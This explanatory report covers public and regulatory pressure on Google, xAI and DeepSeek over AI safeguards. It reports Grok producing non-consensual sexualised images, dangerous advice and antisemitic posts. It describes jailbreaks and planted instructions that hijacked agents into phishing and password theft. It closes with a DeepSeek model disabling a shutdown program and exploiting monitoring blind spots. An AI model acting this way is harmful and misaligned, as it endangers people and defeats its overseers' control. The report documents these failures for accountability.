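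Google also gave no dates, so "early access" could mean two days or two months. The difference greatly affects how much a tester can find and how much a developer can fix.

UK AISI could supply some of this information itself, since it sometimes publishes results for named models. In a September 2026 post, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A similar post about a Gemini model, including the date AISI got access, would give the public most of the information the signatories wanted.

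### Changes in the safeguards themselves

Google's protections against misuse have also grown, and the best-documented change came with Deep Think. Google added measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers about weapons and limited how many requests a user could make. An automated system flagged suspicious use for human reviewers, including weapons specialists. Google could disable the accounts of people who seriously abused the model. Specialist teams also tried to break the protections with jailbreaks, but Google published no success rates for those attempts, so outsiders could not judge how well the protections worked.

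Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold for weapons. It could have argued that the protections prompted by an earlier finding were no longer necessary, but it wrote that it would keep them as a precaution. It also wrote that it was continuing its protections against cyberattacks.

Google then tightened its general rules in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, identifies two main changes. The first is a set of "tracked capability levels", which require Google to assess and reduce a risk once it becomes significant, before the model reaches a critical level. The second is a higher security standard for models that pose misuse risks, with added defences against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. Better security makes a model harder to steal but does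 not address harmful requests from ordinary users.

Google's report on Argon has a chapter on its safeguards. The chapter covers how much harmful use they catch and how well they withstand jailbreaks, with separate sections on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological harm. This kind of evidence was missing for Deep Think, though Google is still reporting on its own product.

Independent confirmation is scarcer. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement about UK AISI's first report on AI trends, describes progress across the industry. The institute's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting round a model's safety rules), compared with minutes for the previous generation of models. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied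 between companies. The figures are not specific to Google, so they cannot show whether Gemini improved as much as its competitors.

The delay to Argon is easier to verify, because anyone who tried to use the model in early October could see that it was unavailable. Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without restrictions eighteen months earlier, but it gave defenders a 13-day head start with Argon, a more dangerous model. The restriction was short, and after 13 October the public depended on Google's filters and monitoring.

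Google attributes the Deep Think protections to its own test results and does not mention outside criticism. The letter came too late to be a cause, since the protections were in place by 1 August. Complaints made that spring were early enough to have had some influence, but the critics had mostly asked for documents, while Google was responding to the risk that its model might help someone build a weapon.

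## Rival researchers' criticism of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025

### What xAI had promised

xAI had made fewer safety promises than Google when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. It had never signed the White House commitments, so critics could hold it to only two things: the Seoul commitments and a safety framework that existed only as a draft.

xAI published the draft on 10 February 2025, in time for the Paris summit. xAI (2025) expected it to apply to "future models not currently in development", which excluded every model that the company had already released or was building. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was not satisfied. Nine days later it named xAI among the companies that had failed to keep every part of the Seoul promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a reprint of the group's press release.

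In the draft, xAI also said it planned to release an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline, 10 May. *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that The Midas Project had pointed this out too. A copy dated 20 February repeated the three-month plan (xAI, 2025), but counting from that date would extend the deadline by only ten days. On 19 August, xAI still had no final framework. A watchdog had thus publicly criticised xAI twice for specific failures, with no visible result, before the rival researchers did.

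The draft is harder to cite against Grok 4 itself, because it covered the model only if xAI had not started developing Grok 4 in February. The Seoul commitments on risk assessment and public transparency applied either way, though they set no deadline for reports on individual models.

### A scandal and a launch in the same week

Grok 4 came out during a scandal about its predecessor. xAI runs an account on X, Musk's social network, where Grok replies to users who tag it. According to *MechaHitler*, a documentary by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and warns about AI risks, late on 7 July an xAI engineer accidentally switched that account to a shelved system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before it reads a user's message). The next day Grok praised Adolf Hitler, insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind left-wing hatred, and called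 itself "MechaHitler". Nobody at xAI noticed the problem until that morning, though because of an earlier scandal the company should by then have had a team watching Grok around the clock. xAI turned off the account's text replies that afternoon, more than 16 hours after the switch.

Members of Congress sent a letter asking about the posts. On 12 July xAI published an explanation, which the software developer Willison (2025) quoted at length. The company blamed several lines of the prompt, including one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".

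xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after it silenced the account. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reported that the company had planned the release before the scandal. The Hitler posts came from the older Grok 3, so a model card for Grok 4 would not have prevented them. But the new model had problems of its own. Willison complained within days that xAI wanted developers to build products on Grok 4 and had not even given them a model card.

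On 11 July, Willison's *Grok* (2025) followed up on other users' reports that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison bought a subscription, asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and on the first attempt saw it search X for Musk's posts on the subject.

### What Marks and Barak wrote

Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted on X on 13 July that xAI had launched Grok 4 "without any documentation of their safety testing". Marks called this "reckless" and a break with the practices of other major AI companies. In posts quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues" too, but wrote that they at least did something to assess safety before release and recorded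 what they found, whereas "xAI does not".

Marks also asked which evaluations xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for additional safeguards (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A good model card answers these questions. Marks cited the searches for Musk's views as an example of worrying behaviour that xAI had not documented.

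Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, wrote a longer thread, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #125*, reproduced. Barak began by admitting to some hesitation about criticising a competitor. After a polite word for xAI's scientists and engineers, Barak called the company's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and said that "MechaHitler" was the smallest problem. The larger ones were these:

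- xAI had published no model card and no information about any dangerous-capability evaluations.
- It was unclear whether the company had given Grok 4 any safety training, since the model offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods.
- xAI had introduced "companions", animated characters for users to talk to. KnowTechie described one as a hyper-sexualised anime character and another as an aggressive panda. Barak thought that they took the worst existing problems of emotional dependence on chatbots and tried to amplify them.

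More broadly, Barak disagreed with people who treat everyday harms, such as bad advice to a suicidal user, as a separate subject from catastrophes. He argued that both require companies to test for risks, publish the results, develop protections and monitor the model after release. In his view, a company that never does this for today's models will not be ready to do it for more dangerous ones.

Marks and Barak posted under their own names, and neither presented the complaint as his employer's position, though Al-Sibai's headline attributed it to the two companies. They also made no formal demands, and neither asked xAI to withdraw Grok 4. The parliamentarians who wrote to Google made three specific requests, whereas xAI had to infer what would satisfy its critics. The obvious answer was a model card with test results.

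### xAI's reply

Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI and runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave the most direct reply. He wrote on X that it was "false" to say xAI had done no dangerous-capability evaluations, but he did not publish any results. xAI did not answer when *Fortune* asked whether a model card existed or would appear.

Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, deserves more credence than a typical company spokesperson because he receives only a symbolic $1 salary and no shares in the company, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor profile from an AI safety conference in Singapore. Marks, as an outsider, could not know that xAI had tested nothing, so Hendrycks's denial is better evidence on that point.

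The denial leaves all three of Marks's questions unanswered. "Dangerous capability evals" could mean an afternoon of multiple-choice questions or months of trials with biologists, and the results could have been reassuring or alarming. If they were reassuring, xAI could have ended much of the argument by publishing a page of them. It may have stayed silent because the results were bad or simply because it had not written them up, and users had no way to tell.

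### What xAI changed in July

On 15 July xAI announced that it had dealt with two problems by changing its prompts, and it published the new wording. The first problem was Grok 4's searches for Musk's views. Willison found that xAI had told Grok to answer from its own analysis rather than from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The second problem was that Grok 4 could answer "Hitler" when users asked for its surname. It has no surname, so it searched the web and found a popular joke about the scandal. xAI instructed it not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

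Some of xAI's defenders blamed the surname problem on people who publicised Grok's failures, because the model was finding their posts. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky argued that the critics were not to blame, and that a model that behaves worse when criticised is badly designed.

xAI's change to the Musk searches addressed one part of Marks's complaint, but the complaint was probably not the main reason for the change. Willison and others had shown the behaviour two days before Marks posted, and anyone with a subscription could try to reproduce it. This made the behaviour more embarrassing than a missing document, and it was also much quicker to fix.

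Changing the prompt is also a shallow fix, because it leaves the underlying model unchanged. 80,000 Hours describes xAI trying this several times in 2025. In February, for example, after Grok said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty, xAI added a prompt instruction against such answers, but users soon got similar ones about Trump. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted after the Hitler posts, concluded that if a small prompt change could produce such extreme behaviour, xAI's approach to safety was much looser than its competitors'.

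xAI also made a small change to its filters. The best account of it is *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous tester whom Mowshowitz calls Eleventhsavi0r. On 10 and 11 July the tester asked Grok 4 for dangerous help in several areas, including chemical weapons, illegal drugs and plague bacteria, without using any sophisticated jailbreak. The model often noted that a request was dangerous and then answered it anyway. By 15 July xAI had added basic keyword filters for some chemical, biological and self-harm requests, but the tester found that they did not block any of the methods in the post. The next day the tester spoke to a member of xAI's safety staff and saw no further changes.

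The post is one anonymous person's work and does not establish that Grok's instructions were accurate. The tester considered the nuclear answers of little practical use and did not test advanced biological weapons. But a test of refusals only has to show whether the model refuses, and Grok 4 mostly did not, which supports Barak's point about dangerous advice. It is less clear whether Barak's criticism influenced xAI's decision to add the filters, because the tester had complained about the same failures and xAI did not explain the decision.

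Readers of the post disagreed about how much refusals matter. One argued that they have almost nothing to do with existential risk, which depends on how capable a model is, and that critics were confusing human extinction with bad publicity. Another replied that a company that lets its model explain how to make nerve gas is negligent, whatever that model can do today. The tester saw no threat to humanity yet but a real danger to suicidal users, who could get instructions just by asking.

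xAI's announcement of 15 July did not mention the model card or the companions. The company had fixed what users could catch in a screenshot, and left alone the complaint that both researchers had put first.

Criticism could reasonably have achieved more here. The writer Sarah Constantin, also quoted by Mowshowitz, considered two explanations for the Hitler scandal. Either xAI had been careless, or nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never behave this way. Constantin thought that ordinary market pressure and public opinion could deal with carelessness, but that the second problem needs research. Mowshowitz believed both explanations were true. A missing model card is the first kind of problem, since xAI's competitors had been publishing model cards for years.

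### Whether the critics' motives matter

OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that compete with Grok, and both pay for testing and reporting that xAI appeared to be skipping, so their researchers' criticism could be seen as self-interested. Barak anticipated this objection and wrote that the criticism was "not about competition". Nobody can verify the motives behind it, but most of the criticism does not depend on them.

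Willison, who was not writing for a rival AI company, had publicly reported that the model card was missing before either researcher posted, and Hendrycks disputed only the claim about testing. Independent evidence also indicated that xAI was weak on testing before Grok 4 came out. A panel of academics and governance specialists graded seven companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), finishing in early July without considering Grok 4. The panel gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and xAI an F on risk assessment. The institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm.

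The critics' motives matter more where readers had to rely on their judgement. "Reckless" and "completely irresponsible" are opinions, and a competitor's employee may use such words more readily than a neutral observer would. Barak's complaint about the companions is the weakest in this respect, because he made a claim about xAI's intentions without giving evidence for it in the thread. Marks also stated flatly that xAI did not assess safety, which an outsider could not know.

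Rivalry can distort the public's view of AI companies even when each criticism is accurate. A researcher at OpenAI can criticize xAI more freely than their own employer, so the public may hear too much about one company's failures and too little about another's. Rivalry can also discourage researchers from speaking. Barak nearly did not post, and Mowshowitz mentions a TechCrunch article that treated such open criticism between laboratories as extraordinary. If other researchers were also reluctant and stayed silent, xAI may have received less expert criticism than its conduct deserved.

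### OpenAI's own missing reports

Barak claimed that every other leading laboratory, including Barak's employer, OpenAI, at least publishes a model card with some evaluations. This was too generous to OpenAI, which had released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report and had published its report on Deep Research more than three weeks after the February launch. Marks, who worked at Anthropic, made the criticism more carefully by acknowledging the problems at OpenAI, a competitor.

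OpenAI's excuse for publishing no system card for GPT-4.1 was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That reason is debatable, but xAI could not have used it, because the company presented Grok 4 as its most advanced model and claimed the lead on several benchmarks. OpenAI published its Deep Research card late, and the same delay would have produced a card for Grok 4 on 1 August. Users still had no card on 19 August, 41 days after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) is dated 20 August.

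OpenAI's lapses weaken the appeal to "industry best practices". Companies broadly agreed that they should publish model cards, but they had no common deadline, and each decided which of its releases needed one. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been late. xAI could fairly have complained that its critics overstated how consistently the industry followed these practices. The best grade for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index was only a C+, which went to Anthropic, and Mowshowitz thought Barak's standard was too low because OpenAI's own precautions were also insufficient.

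This is a good argument for criticising OpenAI too, but it does not make the charge against xAI less true. xAI was also poorly placed to complain about double standards because, as Nolan pointed out, Musk had been calling AI an existential threat since 2014 and had campaigned for stricter regulation.

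## Legislators and regulators against Grok's sexualised images in January 2026

In January 2026, officials in several countries criticised xAI because Grok had been turning photographs of real women and children into sexualised pictures and posting them on X. The rival researchers who criticised Grok 4 could embarrass xAI but had no power over it, while these officials could fine X, sue its owners or block Grok.

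### What Grok's image tool allowed

In 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, which generates pictures and videos from typed requests and has a "spicy mode" for adult content. Fortune (2026) traced the scandal to late December, when Grok's account on X apparently began fulfilling many requests to alter photographs that other people had posted. A user could ask Grok to undress a stranger, and the result would appear as a public post. On 6 January Grok still accepted requests like "put her in a transparent bikini".

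In an early study, the research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women.

Later counts were larger. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The posts covered nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, looked at 11 days and included images of men and children. It sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had made, used AI to help classify them, and judged 12,995 to be sexualised, which scales up to about three million of the total.

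Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or establish whether anyone had consented. Its total may therefore include pictures of willing adults. Its estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less exact than it looks, because it scales up from only about a hundred images in the sample. The *Times* gave a lower figure, but still found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

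Many of the victims were easy to identify. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* lists Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and a child whose "before-school selfie" Grok altered at a user's request to show her in a bikini. As of 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X.

### Warnings in 2025

The European Commission had already questioned X about Grok on 19 September 2025, partly because of that summer's antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. In November, PoliticsHome reported, more than 30 British MPs and peers asked Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, to investigate urgently whether X was breaking the Online Safety Act. Neither was a clear warning to xAI about the image tool, because the antisemitic posts were text and the parliamentarians wrote to Ofcom rather than to xAI.

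xAI hardly needed a warning, though. A company that offers adult images and then lets strangers edit each other's photographs can predict what some of them will ask for. X was also under a legal duty to look for such risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the dangers of their services every year and reduce them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three of these reports without mentioning Grok. In one of them X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

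Vergnolle also cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

### Who demanded what, and with what power

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X and xAI replied by the deadline. On 12 January Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, welcomed the investigation and said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay" (Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*).

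By 6 January, the European Commission had denounced Grok, and officials in France, India, Malaysia and Brazil had condemned the platform and called for investigations. Malaysia also blocked it, with a nationwide restriction taking effect on 12 January, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026).

In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation and on 16 January sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over non-consensual explicit images. Such a letter signals that a lawsuit may follow, but it is not a court order. Attorneys general from 35 states also asked xAI how it was preventing the abuse, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. The *Times* investigation was entered into the record of a House Judiciary Committee hearing on 4 February.

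The European Commission opened its own formal investigation on 26 January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that the Commission would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of putting Grok on its platform. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. X must also keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026).

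Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, followed on 3 February with an investigation of xAI as well as X. The regulator is looking at whether the companies used personal data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

### What X and xAI restricted

The companies introduced three restrictions on Grok's images in the first half of January. The table shows the number of days since Ofcom's first contact on 5 January.

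| Restriction | Date | Days after Ofcom's contact | What it left possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only paying subscribers could make or edit images through Grok's account on X | 8–9 January | 3–4 | Subscribers could carry on as before |
| Measures to stop Grok's account from making intimate images of people | By 15 January | 10 | Users could still ask Grok in private |
| A block on generating such images in places where they are illegal | By 15 January | 10 | Users elsewhere could still make them |

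The first restriction was a poor safeguard. It probably reduced the number of images, and subscribers are easier to trace than anonymous users, but it also meant X was charging for the tool people were abusing. The second restriction addressed the abuse itself and came three days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Ofcom called it "a welcome development" but kept the investigation open.

*Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a summary by the law firm RPC, describes the third restriction, the geographical block. A block like this is the least a global company can do to obey local law. Ofcom had pointed out that British law does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see.

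California's letter and the investigations by the Commission and the Information Commissioner came too late to have caused any of the January restrictions. Ofcom's deadline, the condemnations of the first week and Malaysia's block came early enough to have contributed. X was also getting terrible press, and neither X nor xAI has said which pressure mattered most.

The restrictions helped X with regulators. When the Commission opened its case, it saw no need to order immediate changes, because X had repeatedly tried to control the problem and adjust its filters (Heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*).

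### Whether the restrictions held

Reuters tested Grok's new curbs almost at once. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes how nine Reuters reporters gave Grok a series of prompts to see when it would sexualise pictures of people who had not consented. The reporters posed as abusers, often telling Grok that the person in the photograph was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

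According to a summary by Malwarebytes, a security company, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts in the first round. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it about the subject's vulnerability or humiliation. In a second round it complied with 29 of 43 prompts. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few prompts the drop could be due to chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused identical prompts.

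This test is small and does not measure how often ordinary users succeeded. But it gave Grok every reason to refuse, and its competitors' refusals show that xAI was not facing an unsolved technical problem.

Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualised images, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The January measures therefore reduced the harm, because a picture that Grok posts under a woman's own photograph immediately reaches her, her friends and her employer. But a user who gets the same picture in a private chat can still post it anywhere.

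Ofcom had little power over that second route. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share material with each other. A chatbot that does none of these things falls outside the Act. Ofcom could investigate X for spreading the pictures, but not the standalone Grok service for creating illegal ones. Grok's behaviour improved most where Ofcom had jurisdiction, but the law may not be the only reason, because public posts were also the most embarrassing for X.

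A separate change in British law narrowed the gap slightly by making it illegal, from 6 February, to create an intimate image of someone without their consent or to ask for one. The offence makes users more cautious but does not regulate how companies build chatbots.

### The investigations by December 2026

Eleven months after the scandal neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a finding or imposed a fine over the images.

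Ofcom ran its own tests of Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices that it controlled (Digital Policy Alert (2026)). On 14 October it updated its public page on the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), without giving results from those tests. It had decided to concentrate on X's duties over illegal content and set aside its questions about children's access to pornography. On children's access, it had found that some accounts could get past X's age checks in certain circumstances, a flaw that was not directly connected with the Grok reports and that X fixed immediately.

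Ofcom has also been tightening its general rules, and in September it warned platforms that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

The Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether Europe can enforce the Digital Services Act at all. The case isn't especially slow by the Commission's own standards. That same day, the Commission announced preliminary findings against Meta about scam advertisements, in proceedings it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

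The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, before the scandal, over its blue checkmarks, its advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. That fine is unrelated to Grok's images. X is challenging it in court, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Any fine over Grok would probably meet the same resistance.

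xAI also faces private lawsuits. Vergnolle links to a complaint alleging that it failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", and to accusations that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. It is less clear how far the investigations by California and the Information Commissioner have got.

### Why this says little about weapons

The officials had advantages that critics of biological or cyber safeguards lack. Grok posted the pictures in public, so anyone could see them and researchers could count them. A journalist could check a new filter in an afternoon. A model would give dangerous help with a pathogen in a private conversation, and it takes specialists to judge whether the instructions would work. Google needed specialists for this when it tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

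The victims of Grok's images could also speak for themselves, and one was a deputy prime minister, whereas a failed weapons safeguard has no victims until somebody carries out an attack. Regulators acted after Grok had made a very large number of images, and by then much of the harm was permanent. It would be terrible to wait for that kind of evidence that a biological filter does not work.

Much of the material was already illegal. In Britain it was a crime to share intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, or to possess sexual images of children. Ofcom therefore did not have to convince anyone that the harm was real or create a standard for X to meet. Weapons safeguards have no comparable standard, and even SB 53 does not specify which questions about viruses a model must refuse.

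xAI also loses little by blocking requests to undress strangers in photographs, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make them. By contrast, biologists and security researchers ask many legitimate questions that resemble an attacker's, so a filter that stops attackers may drive these users away too.

xAI's conduct in January is therefore good evidence that it can restrict a product within days when officials threaten to act over something illegal. It is weak evidence about how xAI would treat a danger that only its own staff can measure.

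### The EU ban on nudification apps

In mid-January members of the European Parliament called for a ban on apps that undress people in photographs, citing the images users had made with Grok. The Commission said it was "looking into the matter", according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). The EU was already amending its AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and in May negotiators agreed to add the ban to it. Parliament approved the package in June (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)), by 423 votes to 57, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

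The EU ban covers more than apps built to undress people in images. Companies also may not put an AI system on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the summary in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This rule matters for Grok because it is a general chatbot that complied with abusive requests. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

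The ban may not cover all of the January images. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), it applies to realistic depictions, made without explicit consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini may show neither, even if it humiliates her. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

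Opinions differ on whether Europe needed a new law. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the package through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that there was "perceived to be a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* supports this in part, because the Digital Services Act covers AI tools built into large platforms, as Grok is, but not standalone nudification apps. Vergnolle asks whether officials should enforce existing rules instead. That is a fair question for Grok on X, since the Commission already had a law it could use and still has not ruled.

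National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban. On its first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Together, the ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

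## American criticism of DeepSeek and the response of Chinese developers

American critics of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had far less leverage than the officials who pursued X over Grok's images, who could fine the platform or block it. DeepSeek works from China and publishes its models as files that anyone can download and run. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones and much cheaper to use. Within weeks, Americans were criticising the model's safety.

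### Amodei's statement

On 5 February 2025 Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, published an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Asked for a message to DeepSeek, Amodei called its engineers talented, then described a test that Anthropic had run on DeepSeek's models. The test checks whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Amodei said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". According to TMTPost's *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek for Poor Performance in Bioweapons Safety Test* (2025), the test was one of Anthropic's routine evaluations.

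Amodei did not think the models of the time were dangerous in this way, but expected that they might be later that year or the next. Amodei advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously and said Anthropic would be happy for DeepSeek to copy its safety methods.

This is thin evidence for a strong claim. Amodei described a test of whether the model could provide information that is hard to find, but he reported only that it did not refuse, which is a failure of safeguards. A model with no safeguards can still be unable to provide anything that isn't in a textbook. Amodei did not say which version Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked or how the model had scored, and Anthropic published no results alongside his remark. Five months later, an Anthropic researcher criticised xAI for publishing nothing about its safety tests, although Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself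 asked listeners to take a test of a competitor on trust.

In the same interview, Amodei explained why such criticism would have little force in China. American companies all fall under the same laws, so when one behaves well, the others have reason to fear that legislators will target them. Amodei did not think this kind of pressure could work between the United States and China.

### The case from Washington

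In April 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on DeepSeek. The committee's main complaints were that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, slanted answers to suit the party, copied American models and used restricted Nvidia chips. Help with weapons was not among them. The committee directed its recommendations, chiefly tighter export controls, at Washington rather than DeepSeek.

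Better evidence on safeguards came on 30 September from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models. It ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones through 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies. Two of the results concern safety:

- CAISI tried a common jailbreak on overtly malicious requests. DeepSeek's most secure model, an updated R1, responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.
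- CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them. In simulations the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

These figures are stronger evidence than Amodei's remark because they compare named models, and other researchers can download DeepSeek's models and run similar tests. They do not measure how useful the 94% of answers would have been to a criminal.

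CAISI mixed these results with others unrelated to misuse, including price, performance and how often the models repeated Communist Party narratives. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This message was meant for DeepSeek's potential customers, whom earlier criticism had not deterred. By CAISI's own count, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

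### Why open weights are harder to protect

A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers sees every request. It can filter questions and answers, close an abuser's account and block a new jailbreak for everyone on the day somebody publishes it. A company that releases the weights gives up these powers over every downloaded copy. Before release, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users with some technical skill can train the refusals out and share the altered version.

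The developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Even if the next version is safer, people can keep the old one. UK AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" for hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Critics can therefore affect only the next release, whereas complaints about Grok could improve a product that people were already using.

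Amodei thought that a model's power was what mattered, and that people made too much of the difference between open and closed models. That is reasonable for a weak model, which can do little that it would need to refuse. For a strong model, the developer's most dependable protections are its decisions before release about what to leave out of training and whether to publish the weights.

### DeepSeek's documents and safeguards

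DeepSeek is not known to have replied directly to Amodei, the House committee or CAISI. But in December 2024, a month before it released R1, it was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* records that they pledged to "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public", a commitment Amodei could have cited but did not. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for hacking and for the ability to copy themselves, but did not publish the results.

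DeepSeek published its first substantial safety document in September 2025, as supplementary material to its R1 paper in *Nature*. It rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and higher with DeepSeek's risk control system running. It admitted that jailbreaks could make the model produce plans for making explosives, and that users could weaken its protections through further training. The report is fairly candid, but it appeared eight months after R1's release, and people who download the weights do not get the risk control system. The journal's reviewers deserve more credit for the disclosure than any American politician or rival, because DeepSeek added details about safety in response to their comments.

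The safeguards were slower to improve. In May 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested V4 Pro. CAISI rated that model's family the most capable Chinese one it had evaluated. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards almost every time, and that a public jailbreak written for its predecessor worked unchanged. Open weights do not excuse the second failure, because the jailbreak also worked through DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have blocked it.

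In October, a Chinese safety group provided the first outside evidence of progress. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, but could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in monitoring, and follow deceptive instructions on long tasks.

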